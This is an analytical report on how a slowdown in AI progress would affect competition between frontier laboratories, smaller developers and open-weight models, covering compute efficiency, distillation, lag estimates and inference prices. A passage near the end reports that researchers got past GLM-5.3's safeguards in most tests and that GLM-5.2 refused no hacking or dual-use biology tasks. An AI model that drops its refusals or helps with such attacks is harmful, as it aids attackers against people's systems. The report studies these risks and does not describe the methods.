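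Gundlach and colleagues call the result inconclusive and say the difference between small and large models appears, if anything, constant or growing. That need not contradict their model. They estimate that models with 7 billion parameters were state of the art around 2023, so the gap should keep widening until about 2027. But the largest gap they observed, on a harder version of the MMLU test, came in 2023 and 2024, well before the model predicts.

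## Who gains most when training becomes more efficient?

Some improvements in hardware and algorithms save more compute for large developers than for small ones, and some never spread beyond the company that found them. The catch-up times above don't account for this, because they assume that improvements help every developer equally.

### More developers, better models

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) begins with the simple case in which everyone benefits equally. It treats a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on training compute. When hardware gets cheaper or algorithms improve, any given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Any given budget also buys a better model, which they call the performance effect.

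More efficient training lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the largest developer also gets better performance from the same budget (the performance effect), so by the time others reach its old level, its models have improved.

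Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three developers: a large laboratory that advances the frontier, a company that spends much less, and an academic group with hardly any money. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that they spend $100 million, $1 million and $10,000 on training, and that efficiency improves tenfold every two years. At today's efficiency, capability X would require $1 billion of training compute, and a more advanced capability Y would require $100 billion. In the first case, the laboratory also increases its spending tenfold every two years. In the second, its spending stays at $100 million.

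| | Laboratory's spending grows | Laboratory's spending stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reaches X | year 1 | year 2 |
| Company reaches X | year 6 | year 6 |
| Academic group reaches X | year 10 | year 10 |
| Laboratory reaches Y | year 3 | year 6 |
| Company reaches Y | year 10 | year 10 |
| Laboratory's effective compute in year 6, compared with the company's | 100,000 times | 100 times |

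The freeze greatly reduces the laboratory's lead, but the company and the academic group don't reach X any sooner. They can't reach it until training becomes more efficient, and the laboratory's budget affects that only if it pays for efficiency research. If the freeze also slowed efficiency gains to tenfold every four years, the company would reach X in year 12 and the academic group in year 20. A slowdown could therefore narrow the gap between developers and still delay everyone's access.

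Even with its spending frozen, the laboratory reaches Y in the year that the company reaches X. It stays ahead until performance hits a ceiling. If nothing beyond Y were worth having, the company would catch up in year 10 and the academic group in year 14. Something like this has happened with handwritten digit recognition, where classifiers have been over 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s. A ceiling can also be practical. A voice control system that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Pilz and colleagues make an exception for direct competition, such as share trading or litigation, where a slightly better model can win most of the reward.

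### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much progress developers really share. They collected the training compute and test scores of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

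Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, adjusted for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which turns the usual S-shaped curve into a straight line. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 30 per cent to about 49 per cent. The period term is the same for all models released at around the same time, so it measures shared progress. The developer term captures whatever one company consistently does better than others, the "secret sauce" of the title. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

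Dividing a term by 0.79 gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. The period term is 0.69 for models released from July 2024 onwards, so shared progress since the first year of the data is equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. But the term was already 0.70 for the previous nine months, so the estimates don't show a steady yearly gain.

Mertens and colleagues find that compute accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. The top score rose from 30 per cent in the first period, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 85 per cent in the last, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Greater compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The remainder was −1.3 because, relative to its own company's standards, GPT-4.5 got less out of its compute than Llama 2 did.

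But OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's compute, and the outside estimate in the data, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP or roughly 200 times GPT-4's figure, looks much too high. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives a formula for the cost of training runs, and under its lowest-cost assumptions a run of that size would cost nearly $5 billion. The paper estimates that OpenAI spent only about $500 million on final training runs in 2024. If the true figure for GPT-4.5's compute were a tenth of the estimate and the rest of the equation stayed the same, compute would still have contributed about 2.1 of the 2.5 points of improvement. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the models whose compute came from this kind of estimate, and compute remained the main cause of frontier progress.

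Efficiency matters much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 per cent fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Progress shared across the field contributed about as much to the 50-fold fall as companies' own techniques, which not every developer had.

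Estimates of how much each developer gets out of its compute vary widely. Compared with a group of small developers, DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much, while Microsoft and Nvidia got about 61 times as much. The estimate for OpenAI is about ten times, but it is too imprecise to show that OpenAI had any advantage. The clearest evidence of secret methods therefore comes from companies that made efficient small models, not from the companies leading the frontier.

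Some of that efficiency may come from how compute is counted. Mertens and colleagues calculate it from a model's own size and amount of training text, so a small model that learned from a larger one looks efficient because the larger one's compute is left out. Nvidia, for example, made Minitron 4B by cutting down a bigger model and training the result to imitate it. Individual models also vary widely. After allowing for developer and date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Much of the variation the equation doesn't explain may be due to luck, experimentation or specialisation.

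The study's main weakness is that it stops in March 2025 and leaves out reasoning models, because nobody had good data on the compute those models use while answering. Since then, much of the progress has come from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic has advanced the frontier with fairly small training runs. So the finding that compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance probably describes 2023 and 2024 better than 2026.

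### Savings that grow with scale

The equation also assumes that a better algorithm saves everyone the same proportion of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that this is wrong for the most important improvement of the past decade.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To explain that estimate, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model and replaced its improvements one at a time with older versions. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying them together gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the combined improvements reduced it only 7.9-fold.

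Most of the missing gains came from the transformer, which replaced the long short-term memory network (LSTM) after 2017 and underlies today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly poor level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one.

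The newer design saves more compute at larger scales because its loss falls faster as compute grows. Suppose an older design's reducible loss falls as C^(−0.07) and a newer one's as C^(−0.10), where C is compute measured in multiples of a small scale at which the two are equally good. To match the older design at compute C, the newer one needs only C^0.7, which is less by a factor of C^0.3. That factor roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute and reaches about 60 at a million times the starting scale.

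Gundlach and colleagues extend the measured curves to the training runs of 2023, at about 10^22 FLOP, and estimate that the switch to transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and data cut it another 3.7-fold, and the remaining improvements 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. At 10^16 FLOP, all the improvements together cut it only about 20-fold, less than the roughly 32-fold improvement in hardware from a decade of Moore's law.

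So growth in compute accounts for some of what looks like invention. A modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by 63 per cent a year along the historical trend, only because training runs keep getting bigger, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold.

The size of the effect is uncertain. All the models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the frontier figures extend the curves by about five orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues looked for changes in scaling exponents across hundreds of published models and found the effect negligible. Capabilities also improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. But Gundlach and colleagues compared the two designs directly, which is stronger evidence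 than a statistical fit to a mixed collection of models. Transformers very probably help large developers more than small ones, even if the 352-fold figure is wrong.

### What small developers would have left

AI progress is speeding up in December 2026, but if frontier training runs stopped growing, the leaders would lose any gains that came from growth alone. Small developers would be less affected, since their training runs would keep growing as hardware got cheaper. Most of them can also already use the known compute savings. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, $1 million buys more than 10^23 FLOP, which is beyond the scale at which transformers cut the compute needed 352-fold. But some future improvements may only help in training runs that small developers can't afford.

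The small-scale experiment by Patel and Han is the best guide to what small developers gain from public research. Multiplying the separate gains from data and models gives a 44-fold gain over six years, but when Patel and Han measured the two together, the gain was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with a hundredth of the frontier's budget would need nearly six years to reach the frontier's present level, instead of the nearly five estimated earlier.

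Most of this gain came from data, and Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that the same is true of the field as a whole. This helps small developers, because anyone can train on a well-filtered public dataset. But filtering the same web pages again yields less each time, and leading laboratories now spend billions of dollars on data that they don't release.

A long slowdown might also change which algorithms researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that past improvements favoured large training runs because compute was growing, which gave researchers reason to look for methods that would use it. If compute stayed scarce, they would have more reason to get the most out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Small developers would then benefit from the leaders'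 research as well as their own. This is a plausible guess about incentives, but the shift would take years to have much effect, and nobody knows how many such methods exist.

### The cost of finding new methods

Developing a new method costs far more than using it once. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took only 9.6 per cent of that. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Final training runs also took a small share of spending at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their figures when they listed their shares.

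| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Excluding final training runs, OpenAI had about $4.5 billion of compute and MiniMax had about $110 million. A follower can get by with less if it learns from the leaders which ideas work and skips the failures. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final training runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, without which its share drops to about 12 per cent. Denain and Wu conclude that there is too little evidence to tell whether followers save much on experiments.

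Small developers are also more likely to miss algorithms whose benefits grow with compute. Such an algorithm may look useless in a small experiment, so a developer who can only run small tests would reject it, while a large laboratory could test it at several sizes and see the trend. This may partly explain why modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google, as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes. Scarce compute can encourage efficient ideas, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has produced several, but Epoch AI doubts that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can innovate faster than the leaders.

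AI agents could make some of this research cheaper. In tests that METR published in July 2026, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements quickly but stalled after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding more. That limit would suit small developers, who can afford a few thousand dollars. But more capable agents may keep finding improvements for longer, which would favour whoever can run the most of them. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

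If spending froze now, compute would remain very unequally distributed. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including what it needs to serve customers. That is roughly three times as much as in 2025. On a constant budget, OpenAI could still run far more experiments than most of its rivals. But experiments would be an obvious place to save if falling returns made investors cut the budget.

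### Would leaders keep their methods secret?

Leading laboratories have become much more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues wrote that new methods had come to spread mainly when employees changed companies. Some hardware gains are also private, because Google, Amazon and Meta design their own chips and probably pay less to use them than outside customers do.

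A slowdown would give the leaders another reason to keep their methods secret. Suppose rivals copy a method that cuts training compute to a third. If frontier spending is growing 3.57-fold a year, as in the convergence model, the leader can restore its advantage with about ten months of spending growth. If spending has stopped growing, the leader has to find another method. A secret method would also stay valuable for longer if new methods appeared less often.

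On the other hand, competitors could catch up more easily with leaders that keep their methods secret if those leaders were moving more slowly. Epoch AI points out that even a company that learned a rival's method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps improving. In a slowdown, the leader would improve less in that time. Researchers would still change jobs, perhaps more often if the leaders cut their budgets, and newly released models would still show competitors what was possible. Several laboratories produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, although OpenAI had published little about how it worked.

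Copying helps leaders as well as followers. Large laboratories read the academic literature, hire from smaller rivals and can study any model whose parameters are public. Epoch AI therefore doubts that the spread of ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute. If the leaders stopped publishing while others continued, the exchange would favour the leaders even more.

Which tendency is stronger probably depends on the cause of the slowdown. In a compute slowdown, chips are scarce but still useful, so a method that saves compute becomes more valuable and leaders have good reason to hide it. Under falling returns, saving compute is worth less because the extra compute would improve models only a little. Leaders would then have less reason to hide ordinary efficiency gains, though they would closely guard a method that restored the old returns.

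## How quickly could others copy or download what the leaders have?

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two of its Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. At the growth rates in the convergence model, a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute should be ten or eleven months behind if both compute budgets grow equally fast, and about 20 months behind if both stop growing. Yet the best open-weight models, most of them from Chinese companies with a similar compute disadvantage, are only three to seven months behind on most published measures.

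Copying probably explains a good part of the difference. People who can't train a large model can get the abilities of one mainly by downloading a model whose developer has published its weights, or by distillation, which means training a smaller or cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one.

### Downloading a finished model

A user who downloads a model pays nothing for its training. The user can run it privately, adapt it to a particular task and keep it for good, since nobody else can change or withdraw the copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study from Britain's AI Security Institute, counts these as benefits.

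Running the model still takes hardware. Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each fill more than a terabyte of memory, so most people will use it through a company that has the right chips. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a home computer catch up to frontier performance within a year.

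Downloading also depends on another developer training a strong model and choosing to give away its weights. The weights alone aren't enough to train a better model, because developers usually keep the data and much of the method to themselves.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This takes surprisingly little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs.

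Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold disadvantage but not remove it. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of the method. Savings can look far larger on a single test, as when R1's distilled versions are compared with other models on school-level mathematics.

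Those versions also illustrate what a model loses as it gets smaller:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the original | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
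| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model keeps most of the original's score on MATH but little more than a third of its score on AIME. Anyone who tested it only on MATH would think it was nearly as good as the original.

Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, and a follower that wants a model to reason well in many settings still has to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning. Some followers do this quickly. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai said that all of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2, released about two months earlier, came from further training of the same base model. But closed developers may be able to train directly on feedback from their users, which rivals can't collect by prompting the model. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, calls this the first clear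 technical area in which closed laboratories could dominate.

### How far behind are open models now?

The most recent overall measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had scored as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. By then the leading proprietary model, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368.

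A lag measured this way keeps growing between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind, although neither its score nor the score it had to match had changed.

Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over many days. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The test favours open models, because one counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of statistical resamples. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model's score had to be higher outright.

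In cybersecurity the lag was longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports an Epoch AI result from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3 at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. AISI had tested the older GLM-5.2. On 70 short tasks, it matched closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older.

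The measured lag depends at least as much on the choice of test as on the choice of ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a much longer lag on the eight whose questions are private.

| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall index, December 2026 | 3 months (6 for Ergo) |
| Epoch AI | Overall index, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
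| Barry | Cybersecurity index, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks, July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated attacks, July 2026 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

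Open developers may be training more aggressively towards the public tests, which would explain why their models do worse on private ones. Developers also choose which skills to work on, so the lag in any given ability isn't fixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 to be level with a December 2025 model overall but with a February 2026 model in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 was therefore least behind in cybersecurity, the opposite of what comparing Barry's figure with Raschka's would suggest.

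All these figures compare models that the public can use. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts the delay between the end of training and release at 218 days for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about 114 days for Mythos, the Anthropic model behind the Fable release of June 2026. If Anthropic's current delay is similar, Kimi K3.1 Pro's true lag is closer to seven months than to three. Moonshot presumably has unreleased models too, which would reduce its lag as a company, but the public can't download them.

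Cloutier and colleagues find that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of AI agents. But this trend is based on only three eras. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, used the narrowing gap on a similar index to predict the day open models would draw level. On that day, Raschka found them three months behind. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models in general have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, so a narrower gap over a few months doesn't establish a trend.

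### What would happen to the lag in a slowdown?

Every lag in the table measures how long ago the frontier was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the frontier's present level, which is a forecast. The two are about the same while everyone advances at a steady pace, but they could be very different in a slowdown.

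AI progress is speeding up in December 2026, but the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a sense of the sizes involved. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a six-month lag is worth about seven points. That is close to the eight-point gap Epoch AI measured in early 2026. Now suppose that the frontier slows to six points a year, the rate for models that don't reason, or stops:

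| Frontier's yearly gain | Gap if the follower stays six months behind | Lag if the follower stays seven points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 7 points | 6 months |
| 6 points | 3 points | 14 months |
| None | None, after six months | Grows for as long as the frontier stands still |

If followers lag because they need time to work out what the leaders did, train a model and release it, the lag in months stays constant. A slowdown then gives users of open models something much closer to the best models available.

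But if followers are behind because they have less compute, the gap in points stays constant instead, since capability on an index of this kind rises in line with the logarithm of compute, according to evidence that Fogelson and colleagues cite. Followers would then take longer to close that gap when progress was slow. Both causes apply, so a slowdown would probably shrink the gap in ability, though by less than the middle column suggests.

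Something like this happened in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o mainly to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4, so the best models hardly improved. By December 2024 the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined measure, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. The scores converged partly because the tests were so easy that the best models were nearing full marks. OpenAI had also released its first reasoning model three months earlier, so open models had caught up with a kind of model that the leaders were already moving on from.

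Distillation could make followers slow down along with the leaders. A developer that improves largely by copying stronger models has less to learn as it catches up, and it can't overtake them this way. Suppose a follower gains four points a year on its own and another ten by copying. If the leader slows to six points a year and keeps releasing its models, the follower needs only two points a year from copying to keep pace, so it should narrow the gap. If the leader instead lets nobody outside use its new models, the follower gains only four points and falls two further behind every year. On these numbers, open models would do better if the leader improved quickly and sold access to everyone than if it slowed down and kept its models private.

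### Could the leaders stop the copying?

Laboratories can try to detect and block customers who are collecting answers to train on. Fast Company Middle East reported in April 2026 that Google had complained of one actor who allegedly prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to extract its reasoning. At 10,000 tokens per answer, 100,000 answers would come to 1 billion tokens, a quarter of what it takes to distil DeepSeek-R1. A copier can spread that many prompts over many accounts, and the leader can't stop answering questions without losing its paying customers. It also can't stop anyone from distilling an open model, so a single strong open release gives every other follower a model to learn from.

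Withholding the model altogether is more effective, though it doesn't guarantee a long lead. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. By September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, also had strong capabilities of this kind. Z.ai may have learned from other strong models that went on public sale in the meantime, so the case doesn't show how much followers depend on the leaders' outputs. But it suggests that a restriction by one company delays others by months rather than years.

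A laboratory could go further and use its best models only for its own research. Outsiders would then have no outputs to copy, but the laboratory would have no sales from those models. It could afford this more easily while investors are generous than in a slowdown caused by investors losing patience. Paying customers would also have no access to the models, and published estimates of how far others lag behind the leaders would be too low.

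### Who would pay for open models?

Somebody has to pay to train a model before it can be released for free, and companies keep changing their minds about whether giving models away is worthwhile. Epoch AI recounts that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024. By April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed, then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, opened its models after DeepSeek-R1's success.

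Open weights help Chinese laboratories enter foreign markets. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that low prices and open weights make Chinese models easier to adopt. Customers who don't want to send data to China can run the models on their own machines, and a laboratory short of chips doesn't have to serve all its users itself.

Moonshot also earns some revenue from a model before releasing its weights. It opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying customers on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). After those 12 days, other companies could host the model without having paid to train it. Hosting has become a large business. Fireworks, which serves open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Unless a licence requires hosts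 to share their revenue, little of it helps to fund the developer's next model.

Amazon has a different reason to release Ergo. It rents out computing power, so a good free model can bring in customers for its chips even if the model earns nothing. Amazon would still have that reason in a slowdown. Mistral, in Paris, can sell help with running its models to European companies and governments that don't want to depend on American or Chinese suppliers. Public bodies don't need sales. Some of AISI's safety research requires access to weights, as does much academic work. While the frontier moves fast, a publicly funded model is out of date within months. In a slowdown it would stay useful for years, which would make the expense easier to justify.

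The money for frontier research might run out first. Peter Fenton, a partner at the investment firm Benchmark, expects open models to generate more than 90 per cent of all tokens within 18 to 24 months, according to *AI“下半场”的赛道变了？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社. Fenton argues that the leaders' profit margins will shrink as businesses find they can avoid the leaders' high prices by using "good enough" open models. Lower margins would leave less money for research, and so eventually less for open developers to copy. Fenton isn't a neutral observer, since Benchmark has invested in Ollama, a company that helps people run open models.

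The leaders' sales don't yet show the damage. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue between May 2025 and August 2026, while open models were catching up faster than before. The researchers also still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their own daily work, although the open model Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests. But these sales came while the frontier was advancing quickly. Interconnects observed in February that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks", which persuades customers to pay extra. In a slowdown, new tasks would come less often, and a six-month lead would be worth less. Fenton's argument is therefore weak for 2026 but much stronger for a period of slow progress.

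### Would wider access mean more misuse?

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer monitor users, ban them or take the model back, and anyone with some skill can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Anthropic's own safeguarded models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but SaferAI, a non-profit group, found much the same in the previous version. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

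Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could already cheaply turn published software fixes into attacks on users who had not yet received them. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that its developer, Z.ai, had delayed releasing the weights to finish safety work.

Defenders of open release reply that the same models help people secure their systems, a point that Fasano and colleagues accept. Nathan Lambert, a long-time advocate of open models, reconsidered the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) after a run of critical software flaws came to light in October 2026. Lambert took reports of overstretched security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were being drawn into the repairs, but expected the rise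 in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare by using the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download anything as good. AISI's December follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that the lag had broadly held while the models anyone can download had become more capable.

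A slowdown would change how useful that preparation time is. If the lag stayed at six months while the frontier slowed, defenders would have the same time to prepare for fewer new kinds of attack. But their advantage would shrink, because their closed models would be only slightly better than the ones attackers could download. If the frontier stopped altogether, attackers would soon have models as good as the defenders' own, and safety would depend on how thoroughly defenders had already fixed the weaknesses those models can find.

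## Would the best AI become cheaper to use?

Most people who use AI pay a company for inference, which means running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. In a slowdown, many more of them could probably afford the best model on sale within a few years, because the cost of a given level of performance has been falling about tenfold a year. The best answers might stay expensive, since models often do better when they work for longer, which costs more.

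### Tokens, tasks and the best answer

Companies usually quote a price per million tokens. A customer who wants a job done pays for every token it takes, including those in failed attempts:

cost of a finished task = price per token × tokens per attempt × attempts per success

Getting the best available answer costs even more, because it requires running the strongest model for as long as extra work improves the answer. These three costs can move in different directions. If the price per token falls to a fifth of its current level while agents use ten times as many tokens, each attempt costs twice as much.

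OpenRouter gives developers access to models from dozens of companies. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per token fell 84 per cent between early January and late November. But agents send their instructions, files and earlier results back to the model at each step. Their average request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person.

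Tokens cost less for agents than for people in early November, at $0.12 per million compared with $0.41, partly because sellers charge much less for text they have kept in memory from an earlier request. But on these figures, an agent's request still costs about one cent, seven times as much as a person's. An agent's conversation also averages 112 turns, compared with six for a person's. If each turn is one request, the whole conversation costs over a dollar for an agent and less than a cent for a person.

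Failed attempts raise the cost of using AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the company's multi-hour research tasks but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, completing a research task would take 2.2 attempts on average, and completing a coding task would take four. The real cost is probably higher, because a model that has failed a task once is likely to fail it again, and someone has to check the results.

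### How fast prices have fallen

Epoch AI found that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, at rates that varied by task. Price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model needs. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a follow-up to that analysis, measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year.

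The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) notes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on the science test GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, a roughly 725-fold fall. This is far from typical. At 13-fold a year, the price would fall about 47-fold over 18 months.

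CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* puts the fall at about thirtyfold in the year to August 2026, based on measurements of cost per task by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The estimates cover different tests and periods, so they need not match, but all of them show a very fast fall.

All of them also track a fixed level of performance, but customers keep moving to better models. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's analysis doesn't measure the average price that people pay. YipitData, which tracks spending by large companies as well as use of OpenRouter, found that the average price per token fell by 39 per cent in the second half of 2025 but by only 6 per cent in the first five months of 2026. Large companies were shifting towards high-end models, and the prices they paid had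 barely changed.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Price of Progress* that much of the improvement in top benchmark scores has required more costly models. Customers content with last year's performance have therefore saved a great deal, while those who always buy the best have saved much less. In a slowdown, there would be fewer upgrades to buy, so more customers would keep the savings.

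### A user with a fixed budget

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, the source of the convergence model for developers, contains a second model for people who only want to use AI. In it, Gundlach and colleagues imagine a user who will pay $10^−8 per token, or one cent per million tokens, and never more. The cost of producing a token depends mainly on the number of parameters in the model, so the budget determines how large a model the user can afford:

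affordable size = budget × (operations per dollar) × (parameters run per operation) × (effective parameters per actual parameter)

Better hardware raises the first ratio. Software that avoids unnecessary calculation raises the second. Distillation and better training raise the third, because they let a small model perform like a larger one.

Gundlach and colleagues don't measure these separately. They take the slowest fall in Epoch AI's original price series, ninefold a year, and assume the affordable size grows at the same rate. Prices can also fall because sellers accept thinner margins, so using the slowest estimate reduces the effect of competition on the result.

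If a developer splits compute most efficiently between model size and training data, a model nine times as large needs about nine times as much data, and so about 81 times as much training compute. The model a user can afford therefore improves along the scaling law as if its training compute grew 81-fold a year, while the frontier's effective compute grows 14-fold.

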